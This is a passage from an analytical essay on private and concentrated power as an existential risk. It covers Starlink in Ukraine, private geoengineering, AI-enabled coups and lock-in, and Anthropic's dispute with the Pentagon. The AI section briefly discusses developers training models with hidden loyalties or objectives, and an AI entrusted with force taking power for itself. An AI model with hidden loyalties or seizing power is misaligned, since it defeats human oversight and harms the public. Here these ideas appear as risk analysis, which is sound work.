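The second episode is more serious because it cut off troops who were already using the service. The Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025) reprints a Reuters investigation of it. Three people familiar with the order told Reuters that in late September 2022 Musk had a senior engineer cut coverage in areas including Kherson, a southern region Ukraine was trying to retake. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones went dark, and long-range artillery units struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said this was why their troops failed to surround a Russian position at the town of Beryslav. Ukraine recaptured the town anyway, so the order probably delayed the advance but did not stop it.

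A SpaceX spokesperson called the report inaccurate but did not identify an error, and Musk did not respond to Reuters. A few months earlier, he had written "We would never do such a thing" about shutting off Ukraine's service.

Reuters could not establish why Musk gave the order or how long the outage lasted. Its three sources believed that he feared nuclear retaliation, but this motive for the Kherson shutdown is their inference. One of them dated the shutdown to 30 September, the day Vladimir Putin declared Kherson and three other Ukrainian regions part of Russia. Putin had already promised to defend Russia by every available means.

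### Whether Musk lowered the nuclear risk

A former White House staffer told Reuters that some senior American officials shared Musk's fear. Bob Woodward reported in *War* (2024) that US intelligence at one point that autumn put the chance of Russia using a tactical nuclear weapon at 50%. According to Jim Sciutto's *The Return of Great Powers* (2024), officials worried particularly about a rout of the Russian troops around Kherson. The failed encirclement at Beryslav was a small part of the Kherson campaign.

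Later events are evidence against the fear that Russia would use nuclear weapons, at least over Crimea. Ukraine attacked the fleet at Sevastopol with sea and air drones on 29 October 2022, and Russia responded by suspending an agreement on grain exports for a few days. Ukraine recaptured the city of Kherson in November and hit the fleet's headquarters with missiles in September 2023, and Russia used no nuclear weapon after either. There may still have been some danger in September 2022. Russia withdrew from Kherson in good order, and it might have reacted more strongly if Ukraine had trapped thousands of its soldiers there. Sinking most of the fleet at once could also have provoked Russia more than a series of smaller attacks.

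Refusing to support an attack can also raise the risk of nuclear use by prolonging the war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Crimea attack would have added 1 percentage point to the chance of nuclear use, and that each extra month of war adds 0.1 points. Musk's refusal would then have reduced the total risk only if it prolonged the war by less than ten months. Giving in to a nuclear threat may also encourage further threats.

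Even a nuclear strike in Ukraine would not have been a global catastrophe unless it led to a much wider war. If a strike had a 5% chance of doing so, an attack with a 1% chance of provoking a strike would carry a 0.05% chance of general nuclear war, or 1 in 2,000. A careful government would refuse many operations at those odds. The real odds may have been ten times higher or a hundred times lower, so nobody can say with confidence whether Musk made the world safer.

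### Who should have decided

The US government was better placed than Musk to judge the nuclear risk. It had intelligence on Russia's forces and direct contact with Moscow, whereas Musk's known source on Crimea was an ambassador whose job was to deter the attack. Voters can also punish a president for a bad decision, but nobody inside SpaceX could overrule Musk, because he outvotes its other shareholders. Ukraine had the strongest claim to choose its own targets, but a nuclear war would have killed people in many other countries.

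Private control of Starlink may have made little difference over Crimea, because a government might have made the same choice. The Biden administration withheld long-range missiles from Ukraine for more than a year, partly because it feared escalation, and US sanctions were one reason that Starlink didn't work in Crimea.

Kherson is different because the United States was supplying rockets for the offensive there, so its officials are unlikely to have blinded Ukrainian artillery in the middle of it. Ukrainian officials phoned the Pentagon in a panic and got few explanations, which suggests that the Pentagon did not know the cause of the outage. If the Reuters account is right, Kherson is the clearest case in which one owner's judgement replaced that of two governments on a question of nuclear risk.

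But without Musk, Ukraine might not have had a comparable network to lose. No other company had thousands of low-orbit satellites that could connect an army through small, portable dishes. SpaceX itself sent the first terminals within days of the invasion.

### What government contracts have changed

The Pentagon began paying for some of Ukraine's Starlink service under a contract in 2023. SpaceX also created Starshield, a version of Starlink for governments. According to Isaacson, Starshield lets the US government decide how the military uses the service in Ukraine and elsewhere. Musk no longer has to approve each operation that uses it.

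These contracts cover only part of the service. Ukraine had received more than 50,000 terminals by April 2025, according to the Reuters report in The Asian Age, and many came from Poland, Germany and other donors. SpaceX also had about $22 billion in contracts with the US government, which gave each side leverage over the other. When President Trump and Musk quarreled in 2025, Trump threatened to cancel contracts, and Musk threatened to decommission the spacecraft that carries American astronauts. Musk soon withdrew his threat, but Lori Garver, a former deputy head of NASA, said the government needed "some contractual assurances" that he would not cut it off.

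Government control also has risks for Ukraine. Reuters reported in February 2025 that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Kyiv for a minerals deal. Musk denied the report. Depending on one network is dangerous even when nobody wants to interrupt it. In July 2025 a software failure took Starlink down worldwide for about two and a half hours, including along the Ukrainian front.

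### How particles in the stratosphere cool the planet

Large volcanic eruptions put sulphur gases into the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up. There the gases mix with water vapour and form tiny droplets that reflect some sunlight back into space. LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering* notes that the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the world by about 0.5°C for a few years. Stratospheric aerosol injection would imitate this cooling effect by using aircraft to release sulphur dioxide or another reflective material.

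Altitude matters because rain soon washes particles out of the lower atmosphere. According to *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?* (Roberts, 2026), sulphur pollution near the ground lasts days or weeks, while particles in the stratosphere typically stay for 12 to 18 months and reflect considerably more sunlight. Fossil fuel pollution already produces a crude version of this effect by accident, hiding around 0.5°C of warming. Scientists still disagree by a factor of two about some of the basic physics of the particles.

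Solar geoengineering leaves greenhouse gases in the air, so carbon dioxide would keep making the oceans more acidic. Rainfall would not return to its old pattern everywhere, and sulphur could slow the recovery of the ozone layer.

### What it would cost

The economist Gernot Wagner's book *Geoengineering* puts the early cost of solar geoengineering at single-digit billions of dollars a year. *Stratospheric aerosol injection tactics and costs in the first 15 years of deployment* (2018), which he wrote with Wake Smith, estimated an average of $2.25 billion a year over those 15 years. No existing aircraft could carry large loads high enough, so they assumed a new design. They also assumed about 4,000 flights in the first year and 60,000 in the fifteenth. Smith later estimated that a larger programme would cost about $18 billion a year for each degree of cooling.

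These sums are small for a large government, but most billionaires could not pay them for long. The 3,302 people on the UBS list have an average of about $6 billion each, enough for less than three years at the early annual cost. A few dozen people could afford the roughly $34 billion needed for the first 15 years. Musk's $890 billion would pay for one degree of cooling for 49 years if he could sell his shares without lowering their price.

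A smaller scheme that cooled only the polar regions would need much larger airports in the north and two new ones in the south. According to Harvard Magazine's *Emergency Response to Climate Tipping Points* (2024), Smith estimated that this would cost about $15 billion and concluded that "only the largest economies in the world" could afford it. Dozens of individuals have $15 billion, so on price alone this is clearly wrong. The stronger objections to a private scheme concern aircraft, airports and permission.

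### Why a sudden stop is dangerous

If countries kept burning fossil fuels while particles reflected sunlight away, the warming the particles masked would grow each year. Somebody would have to replace the particles continually. If they stopped, the particles would fall out of the atmosphere within a year or two, and most of the masked warming would return within about a decade. If the particles had been cooling the planet by one degree, it would then warm several times faster than it is warming now. Researchers call this rapid warming termination shock. IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) warns of catastrophic consequences for biodiversity and farming.

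Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (2018) that this danger is smaller than it seems. The cooling would fade slowly enough to leave several months for a restart, every country would have a strong reason to want one, and governments could keep spare aircraft ready. A shock would therefore require a failure that kept every country from restarting for a long time.

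In *Double Catastrophe* (2013), Seth Baum, Timothy Maher and Jacob Haqq-Misra describe how a nuclear war or a severe pandemic could stop the injections and expose the survivors to rapid warming just as they were trying to recover. This is the most plausible path from geoengineering to an existential risk, although it requires another catastrophe to happen first.

Relying on a private sponsor would add more ordinary reasons why solar geoengineering could stop. Companies go bankrupt, and rich people die, change their minds or lose their money. Musk lost nearly half of his fortune in the summer of 2026. If a billionaire's project were offsetting a degree of warming when the money ran out, governments would have to take it over or accept the rapid warming that followed.

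### Make Sunsets and Stardust

Make Sunsets is the only company known to have released particles for solar geoengineering. It launched its first balloons of sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*, and moved to Nevada and California after Mexico's government said it would ban the practice. It raises money from venture capitalists and sells "cooling credits" to the public. In April 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) demanded information about the launches. The company replied that it had released about 0.1 tons in total, and it was still launching balloons in February 2026.

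Pinatubo released about 17 million tons of sulphur dioxide. If cooling is proportional to the amount released, 0.1 tons would cool the planet by about three billionths of a degree. Make Sunsets sold $100,000 in credits in 2025, according to a Washington Post report cited by Cohen, a critic of climate policy, in *If You Wanted Proof the Climate Cult Is A Bunch of Folks*. By December 2026 the company had 13 months of cash left, according to Kloosterman (2026) in *What happened to Make Sunsets?* It has been physically harmless so far, but it shows that a tiny firm can start releasing particles before dealing with regulators.

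Stardust Solutions is much better funded. Three Israeli physicists, two of whom had worked as nuclear physicists for the Israeli government, founded it in 2023. It has raised $75 million, including a $60 million round led by the venture firm Lowercarbon Capital, according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026). It wants governments as customers, and its chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, has said it will not deploy its technology until they authorise it, Meyer (2025) reported.

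Stardust kept its particles secret at first and made scientists sign confidentiality agreements before studying them. In May 2026 it disclosed that they are spheres of amorphous silica half a micron wide, which aircraft would release about 18 kilometres up, as Hiar (2026) reports in *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed*. This kind of silica isn't known to harm people at low doses, unlike the crystalline dust that damages stonecutters' lungs. The company posted six papers, most of them written with university experts, but they had not yet gone through peer review. According to SRM360, which publishes information about the field, Stardust had also planned test flights from April 2026 that would draw stratospheric air into an aircraft and expose particles to it on board.

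In a 2023 presentation to investors, Stardust projected full-scale deployment as soon as 2035 and revenue of about $1.5 billion a year. The company says the presentation no longer reflects its thinking. Shuchi Talati, who runs a nonprofit on the governance of solar geoengineering, objected that a company should not decide for itself what counts as safe and then vouch for its own compliance. Her objection is fair, and it resembles the complaint about AI developers that write their own safety frameworks. An investor who needs a return also has a reason to prefer that governments buy cooling, even when cutting emissions would serve those governments better.

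Start-ups are new to this research, however. Nonprofits and public institutions did most of it until recently, according to LatestLY. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that more than 250 people attended a three-day summit on deliberate climate intervention in Reykjavik in October 2026. If Stardust closed, universities, charities and governments would probably continue the work, perhaps more slowly and more openly.

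### Greenfinger and the unilateralist's curse

In *On the Regulation of Geoengineering* (2008), the political scientist David Victor described the fear of private geoengineering by imagining "a lone Greenfinger, self-appointed protector of the planet", who could force a good deal of it on the world with a small part of Bill Gates's fortune. The name is a play on the James Bond villain Goldfinger, though Greenfinger has good intentions.

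*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, also models well-intentioned actors. They all want the best outcome for the world, but each estimates the value of an action with some error. If the action is harmful, a larger group is more likely to include someone who overestimates its value and goes ahead. In one of the paper's examples, twenty countries can each cool the planet. Nineteen decide that the harm would exceed the benefit, but one disagrees and cools the planet.

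If each of *n* actors has an independent chance *p* of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With *p* at 2%, the danger grows quickly:

| Actors able to act | Chance that somebody wrongly acts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 100 | 87% |

The formula assumes that the errors are independent, which is doubtful for geoengineering. People considering it read the same papers and use similar climate models, so if one is wrong, the others may be too. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all hundred judge alike and a 50% chance that they judge independently. The total risk is then half of 2% plus half of 87%, or about 44%. If the chance that they judge alike is 90%, the total risk is about 10%. Shared errors weaken the curse, but they also remove the benefit of a second opinion.

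Actors also watch one another. A billionaire has good reason to reconsider acting after noticing that ninety-nine others have looked at the same evidence and held back. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend this kind of deference, or agreeing to act only if the group approves. But once somebody has gone ahead without punishment, others are more likely to do the same.

A second problem, which the economist Martin Weitzman called the free-driver problem, can arise even when nobody makes a mistake. *The Geoengineering Put* (Shue and Hartzmark, 2026) applies it to financial markets. Because cooling is cheap, a single vulnerable country could cool the whole planet, including countries that would rather stay warm. Better information would not settle that conflict, because the countries want different temperatures.

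### Whether governments could stop a private deployer

The best reply to Victor is that a Greenfinger would need much more than money. In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) consider a programme that lowers global temperature by 1°C by mid-century. It would need at least a hundred specialised aircraft. They think only ten states could manage this, and only the United States and China could carry on against strong opposition from other countries.

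A private deployer of solar geoengineering would be far more exposed to government action. Governments could ground the aircraft, close the airports, arrest the sponsor or freeze their bank accounts. Erin Sikorsky, a former American intelligence official, told Hiar that the United States and China "could stop somebody from doing this if they wanted to". They would also have time to act, because the particles from a few months of flights would soon fall out of the air. Stopping early would cause little termination shock because the scheme would have hidden little warming.

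This weakens the curse. If governments stopped 95% of wrongful attempts, each actor's 2% chance of going wrong would become a 0.1% chance of doing lasting harm. The chance that at least one of a hundred independent actors does lasting harm would fall from 87% to about 10%. The curse is far more dangerous when nobody can undo the action, such as publishing the recipe for a pathogen.

Jehn's *Who shapes global risk?* (2026) describes a related model by Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson, in which an attacker using biological weapons has to complete a series of difficult steps, and resources help with each one. Suppose there are five steps, and that ten powerful actors each have an 80% chance of passing each step, while a thousand weak ones each have a 10% chance. If all of them tried, the expected number of successes would be about three among the powerful actors and 0.01 among the weak ones. Counting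 everyone who might want to cool the planet therefore exaggerates the danger, because only a few of them could complete every step.

Balloons might avoid the need for a fleet of aircraft. In *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, Reynolds and Wagner consider a scheme in which campaigners or individuals release large numbers of balloons, perhaps with a state's secret support. Police would find this harder to stop than flights from an airfield. But Make Sunsets' balloons seem to have carried about a kilogram of sulphur dioxide or less on average, so releasing a million tons a year would take roughly a billion of them. Larger balloons would reduce the number needed but be easier to spot.

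Governments might not want to stop a private deployer. The biodiversity treaty's moratorium on large-scale geoengineering is not strictly binding, and the United States never joined the treaty. Several American states have banned geoengineering, but a sponsor could fly from somewhere else. A hot country that was losing harvests might welcome a sponsor who could pay for a programme it could not afford alone. A billionaire with enough political influence might even persuade the United States not to interfere. A realistic Greenfinger would therefore pay for a willing government's programme or lobby a powerful government for permission.

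### Too many decision-makers or too few

The risk from geoengineering grows with the number of people able to do it, whereas Ukraine was vulnerable because it depended on one person. If Ukraine had two equally good networks, and each owner had an independent 2% chance of wrongly cutting the country off, the chance of losing both would be 0.04%. On this reasoning, governments should encourage rivals to Starlink but limit the number of actors who can cool the planet without wider consent.

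But more suppliers would help only if cutting off Ukraine was a mistake. If Musk was right that the attack on Sevastopol might start a nuclear war, ten competing networks would have made the world more dangerous, because any one of them could have guided the drones. The unilateralist's curse would then apply to Starlink too. Competition lets customers get around an owner's decision, whether good or bad. For decisions that could start a nuclear war, it is therefore better to have several suppliers and give a government the power to forbid all of them from supporting a particular attack.

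Geoengineering could also come to resemble Starlink. Stardust is seeking patents on its particles and other technologies, and is also developing systems to disperse and monitor the particles. A government that bought all of this from Stardust might find it hard to change supplier, and could not safely stop spraying while it looked for another. The company could then raise its price or refuse service, and an interruption would affect everyone on earth. Governments could reduce this danger by keeping aircraft that can spray sulphur dioxide, which nobody can patent.

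## Using advanced AI to seize lasting power

Governments can overrule the owner of a satellite network or a fleet of spray aircraft because they command police, soldiers and courts. Some researchers fear that advanced AI could let a small group take control of those institutions, or make them irrelevant, and then keep power permanently. The group might come from an AI company, or it might equally be a president and a few generals.

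### Why rulers have needed other people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that anyone who wants to seize or keep power needs many people to obey, because nobody can collect taxes, run a railway or put down a revolt alone. In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and declared a new German government under Wolfgang Kapp. Civil servants refused his orders, workers went on strike across the country, and his government collapsed within days. The Soviet hardliners who tried to take power in August 1991 failed after three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

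If AI systems could do the work of civil servants and soldiers, the leader of a coup would not need their consent. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar name three conditions that would make such a coup easier: AI systems that obey one leader instead of the law, systems with loyalties that their users cannot detect, and a few people's exclusive access to the most capable systems.

Hadshar later widened the argument in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. She worries about a world in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. A coup in one country would be only a step towards that, since no government today makes all those decisions.

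The argument depends on how much human work AI can replace. Hadshar cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the same chance that every occupation would be automated by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so a gap of nearly 70 years suggests that neither date deserves much weight. A coup would not require full automation, because the plotters would need to replace only the people whose refusal could stop them.

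The need for human cooperation is also a weaker safeguard than the strike against Kapp suggests. 80,000 Hours notes that 60 soldiers were enough to depose the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. Small forces can win when everyone else waits to see what happens. But coups almost never occur in mature democracies, so AI would make the most difference in the countries that now seem safest.

### Force, wealth and information

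Armies may come to rely on autonomous weapons. If these obey whoever holds a particular office, that person could turn them against the legislature. A developer could also train systems to secretly favour its own leaders. Researchers have trained AI models with hidden objectives, though so far the objectives have been simple and easy to find. Because human soldiers can refuse an illegal order, Hadshar and others want developers to train military AI to follow the law. They also want independent auditors to look for hidden loyalties. Generals have good reason to agree, because they don't want weapons loyal to somebody else, but they may skip the audits if a rival country is deploying its own weapons quickly.

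The second route is wealth. A government that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and content. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares this to the "resource curse" of countries that depend on oil revenue. The evidence that oil weakens democracy is mixed. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that countries dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), which followed countries over many decades, found no such effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. If the comparison holds, established democracies may be able to keep their institutions when workers matter less to the economy.

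Controlling information would help someone seize power by either route. People may depend on AI advisers to understand a fast-changing world, and the advice could favour the companies that supply it, by design or through careless training. Secrecy about what the best systems can do would have a similar effect. Hadshar doubts that control of information would be enough to concentrate power by itself, but it could stop the public from noticing a seizure of power in time to resist.

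*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a related danger that doesn't require anyone to plot to seize power. In this scenario, companies and governments replace workers and officials because AI is cheaper, and people come to prefer films, advice and even companionship from AI. Each choice may be sensible for whoever makes it. But institutions that no longer need people's work, taxes or attention have less reason to serve them, and voting may not be enough to change that. Gradual disempowerment could end with no humans in charge, whereas Hadshar's scenario always leaves some. Removing a few ambitious billionaires would do little to prevent it, because their successors would face the same pressure to cut costs.

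### How fast one actor could outgrow the world

The wealth route is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose that a company or small country produces 1% of the world's output and grows by 30% a year, while everyone else grows by 3%. At the start the others produce 99 times as much as this actor. For it to reach 99% of world output, it must produce 99 times as much as the others, so the ratio between them has to change by a factor of 99 × 99, or 9,801. The ratio changes by a factor of 1.30/1.03 each year, so the time needed is

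ln(9,801) / ln(1.30/1.03) ≈ 39 years.

If the actor doubles its output every year, it needs about 14 years.

| Actor's yearly growth | Years to reach 10% of world output | Years to reach 50% | Years to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36 | 70 | 140 |
| 30% | 10 | 20 | 39 |
| 100% | 4 | 7 | 14 |

The starting point is larger than any existing company. Walmart's revenue of $680 billion equals about 0.6% of world GDP, according to 80,000 Hours, but most of that pays for goods that other firms made, so Walmart's own output is much smaller. No large economy has sustained growth of 30% a year either. China managed about 10% a year for three decades.

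Davidson gives a different reason for a widening gap in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Today a country cannot simply turn extra output into extra workers, but with advanced AI and robots it could, and those workers would produce still more output. In his simplest model a country's growth rate is proportional to its size, so output follows

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

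where Y₀ is output at the start and *k* sets the speed. An economy twice as large grows twice as fast, and the largest one eventually produces nearly everything, even if all countries have the same technology. The equation also gives infinite output after a finite time, so it can hold only until something runs out. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth this much.

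### Why the leader might fail

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world, because the other countries can form a trading bloc. In Davidson's model, if the United States had a quarter of world output and all the other countries formed one bloc, the bloc would grow faster, so a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. He thinks a country could reach that share through a lead in AI, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. An alliance could also reach it, but its members might worry that some of them would later exclude the others. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25.

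A company that starts with 1% is in a much weaker position. It would have to buy most of its chips, energy and minerals from people it was about to make irrelevant, and they could refuse to sell.

Davidson finds imitation the most convincing objection. The 39-year figure assumes that nobody copies the leader and that the others keep growing at 3%. If copying let them grow at 20%, the leader would need about 115 years. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to factories in Germany and elsewhere, so many of the new machines would be built outside the United States. A government could ban such sales, but voters might object to becoming poorer for the sake of dominance. A group that had already staged a coup would face fewer objections to a ban.

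Rivals could find it harder to copy a leader's technology if AI takes over the research. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that rivals could no longer recruit human spies in a laboratory where no human knows the secrets. The commenter thinks even a small nation with a long enough lead could then outgrow the rest of the world, unless others attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

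Forethought's analysis deliberately leaves out military intervention, which is probably the most important obstacle for a company. In Davidson's account, a company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It would then need more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. If it began with $1 trillion and had nine months before a rival caught up, its capital would have to double every month. Davidson expected a doubling time of about a year at first, though he later became less sceptical. At that rate, the company would need nearly nine years. During that time, any major government could tax the company, break it up or seize its factories. Davidson considers it plausible but unlikely that one company would succeed.

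Growth also has physical limits. After 39 years at 30%, the actor in the first example would produce nearly 280 times what the world produces now. If energy use rose in proportion, the planet could hardly supply it. Davidson suggests a leader might expand into space, because only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. A country with a temporary lead could make it permanent by claiming most of the solar system. But he doesn't know whether being first would let the country take more than its share, and rivals would have strong reason to stop it.

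The economic route therefore looks weak for a company unless it already controls a government or has the support of one. In that case, control of the government would matter more than the company's growth rate.

### Whether lock-in is an existential catastrophe

Bostrom's 2002 article listed a "repressive totalitarian global regime" among existential risks, and Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, also covers such a regime. Other definitions count only deaths. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting project that began in 2022, defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years and extinction as a population below 5,000, so a bloodless world dictatorship would not meet either definition.

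People who accept a definition like Bostrom's can still disagree about what counts as a drastic loss. If the rulers were kind and everyone lived in comfort, someone who values political power only as protection against abuse would see little harm, while someone who values it for its own sake would see a great deal. Hadshar also points out that such rulers might never correct their moral mistakes. If the Victorians had fixed their values permanently, for example, even a prosperous future would include their errors.

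Permanence is harder to establish. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance, it must reduce the yearly risk to 0.07%. AI might help with that by removing common causes of a regime's fall:

- Dictators die, but AI systems could go on applying a dead ruler's values.
- Strikes and uprisings threaten a regime that needs workers and soldiers, and would have little effect on one that needs neither.
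- A foreign army can overthrow a tyrant, unless the tyrant rules the whole world.

Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI institutions could pursue fixed goals for millions of years. A regime might last this way, but nobody can test the argument, and a ruling group might still split or lose control of its AI. A world tyranny would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if it fell after 500 years and humanity then recovered its prospects.

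### What 272 experts estimated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of expert estimates on this danger. The study used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

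The experts considered 24 risks from AI over the next five years. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as now, and again assuming that they take practical, cost-effective precautions. Participants rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, so between 34 and 163 of the 272 participants rated each risk.

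The panel's average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome from "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" was 18.0%, with a 95% interval of 12.1% to 24.8%. With precautions, the average fell to 11%. The interval covers uncertainty about the panel's average, so it is much narrower than the range of individual opinions. When the researchers asked everyone to pick their top three concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation, which ranked second after weapons and cyberattacks.

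The 18% covers more than the chance that somebody will seize the world for ever. An outcome could count as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion (less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output), or a harm such as worldwide democratic collapse. The category also included unfair sharing of AI's benefits, so an expert who expected AI to make the rich much richer could have given a high figure without expecting a coup.

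Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that "authoritarian lock-in" may be comparable in severity to 100 million deaths rather than one million, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. If one in twenty of the panel's catastrophes were a permanent seizure of power, the chance of such a seizure would be 0.9%, but one in twenty is an invented figure and the study provides no way to estimate the real one. The study is better evidence that many specialists take concentrated power seriously than of how likely lock-in is.

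### The case for concentration

Concentrated power might reduce other dangers. A sole AI developer would have no rivals to race against. If one country held all the power, wars between great powers would end. A single holder of dangerous AI could keep it from terrorists.

Most of these benefits arrive only after somebody has won. Before then, the prospect of permanent rule makes losing much worse, and in the race model greater enmity leads teams to accept more risk. A country that expected to lose might attack the leading country while it still could. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who use AI to stage a coup have to trust it with force and cannot easily have other humans oversee it, so an AI with unintended goals could take power for itself. 80,000 Hours leaves open whether concentration would, on balance, raise or lower the other risks from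 AI. The argument about terrorists is the strongest of the three, but several developers can also restrict access if the law requires it.

Restraining companies may strengthen governments. An official with the power to inspect and direct every AI developer could prevent a coup by a company's chief executive, but might be better able to carry out one himself. The constitutional answer is to divide that power, which could mean giving Congress, the courts and outside auditors each access to capable AI and to information about how the executive branch uses it. This would be slower than giving one agency full control, and more people would be able to leak dangerous capabilities.

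Public warnings could also prompt a scramble for power, because a politician who thinks rivals are planning to seize it may act first. For this reason, Hadshar advises most people only to keep the danger of a power grab in mind, and she prefers work such as audits, which would be of little use to a plotter. But the people who control the best systems can think of these possibilities without help, so silence would mostly leave legislators and voters uninformed.

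### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense tested whether a company can restrain a state. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. That September the department insisted on being able to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic said in its later court petition that it had agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

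Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, gives a different account. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Both of the uses in Anthropic's account could aid a coup. Surveillance could help a ruler find opponents, and autonomous weapons could replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on those opponents.

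On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. The government had historically reserved that label for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). Days earlier, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

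The department relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it and had no real reason to believe the company would sabotage its model. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Defence contractors therefore cannot use Claude in their work for the department, but other federal agencies can still use it.

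In October, Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

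Anthropic kept its two limits, but it had little power to stop the government from using another company's AI to do what those limits prohibited. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its supplier. If five developers each had an independent 50% chance of refusing a request, the chance that all five refused would be about 3%. According to Freedom Bunker, the department still used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed.

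Resistance was also expensive. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic said the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The company could bear this, and it was valued at almost $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November. A small supplier would probably have given in. Here, a company's great wealth made it easier to resist a possible abuse of state power.

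The appeals court's worry was reasonable up to a point, because an army that depends on a private supplier can lose the service at a critical moment, as Ukrainian troops did near Kherson. The government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), but the judges thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, who replied that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Her distinction matters for preventing coups because a customer can plan around a limit stated in a contract, but not around a hidden loyalty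 it doesn't know about.

Elected officials have a better claim than a company to decide how an army fights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts this for operational decisions and says the two limits concerned only broad areas of use. But "all lawful uses" protects citizens only as well as the law does, and Congress wrote most surveillance law before AI could read millions of people's messages at once. If Congress wrote the two limits into law, they would bind the department whichever supplier it chose, and would not depend on one company's principles or finances.

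## Billionaires' funding of existential-risk reduction

Anthropic's wealth helped it resist the Pentagon, but a more common defence of large fortunes is that they fund charity. A few rich donors pay for most of the independent research on existential risk, and without them much of it might not exist.

### Why concentrated wealth could help

If a research project prevents a pandemic, everyone benefits, including people who paid nothing. Companies therefore find such research hard to sell, and most people wait for somebody else to fund it. Governments can fund it through taxes, but politicians get little credit for preventing disasters.

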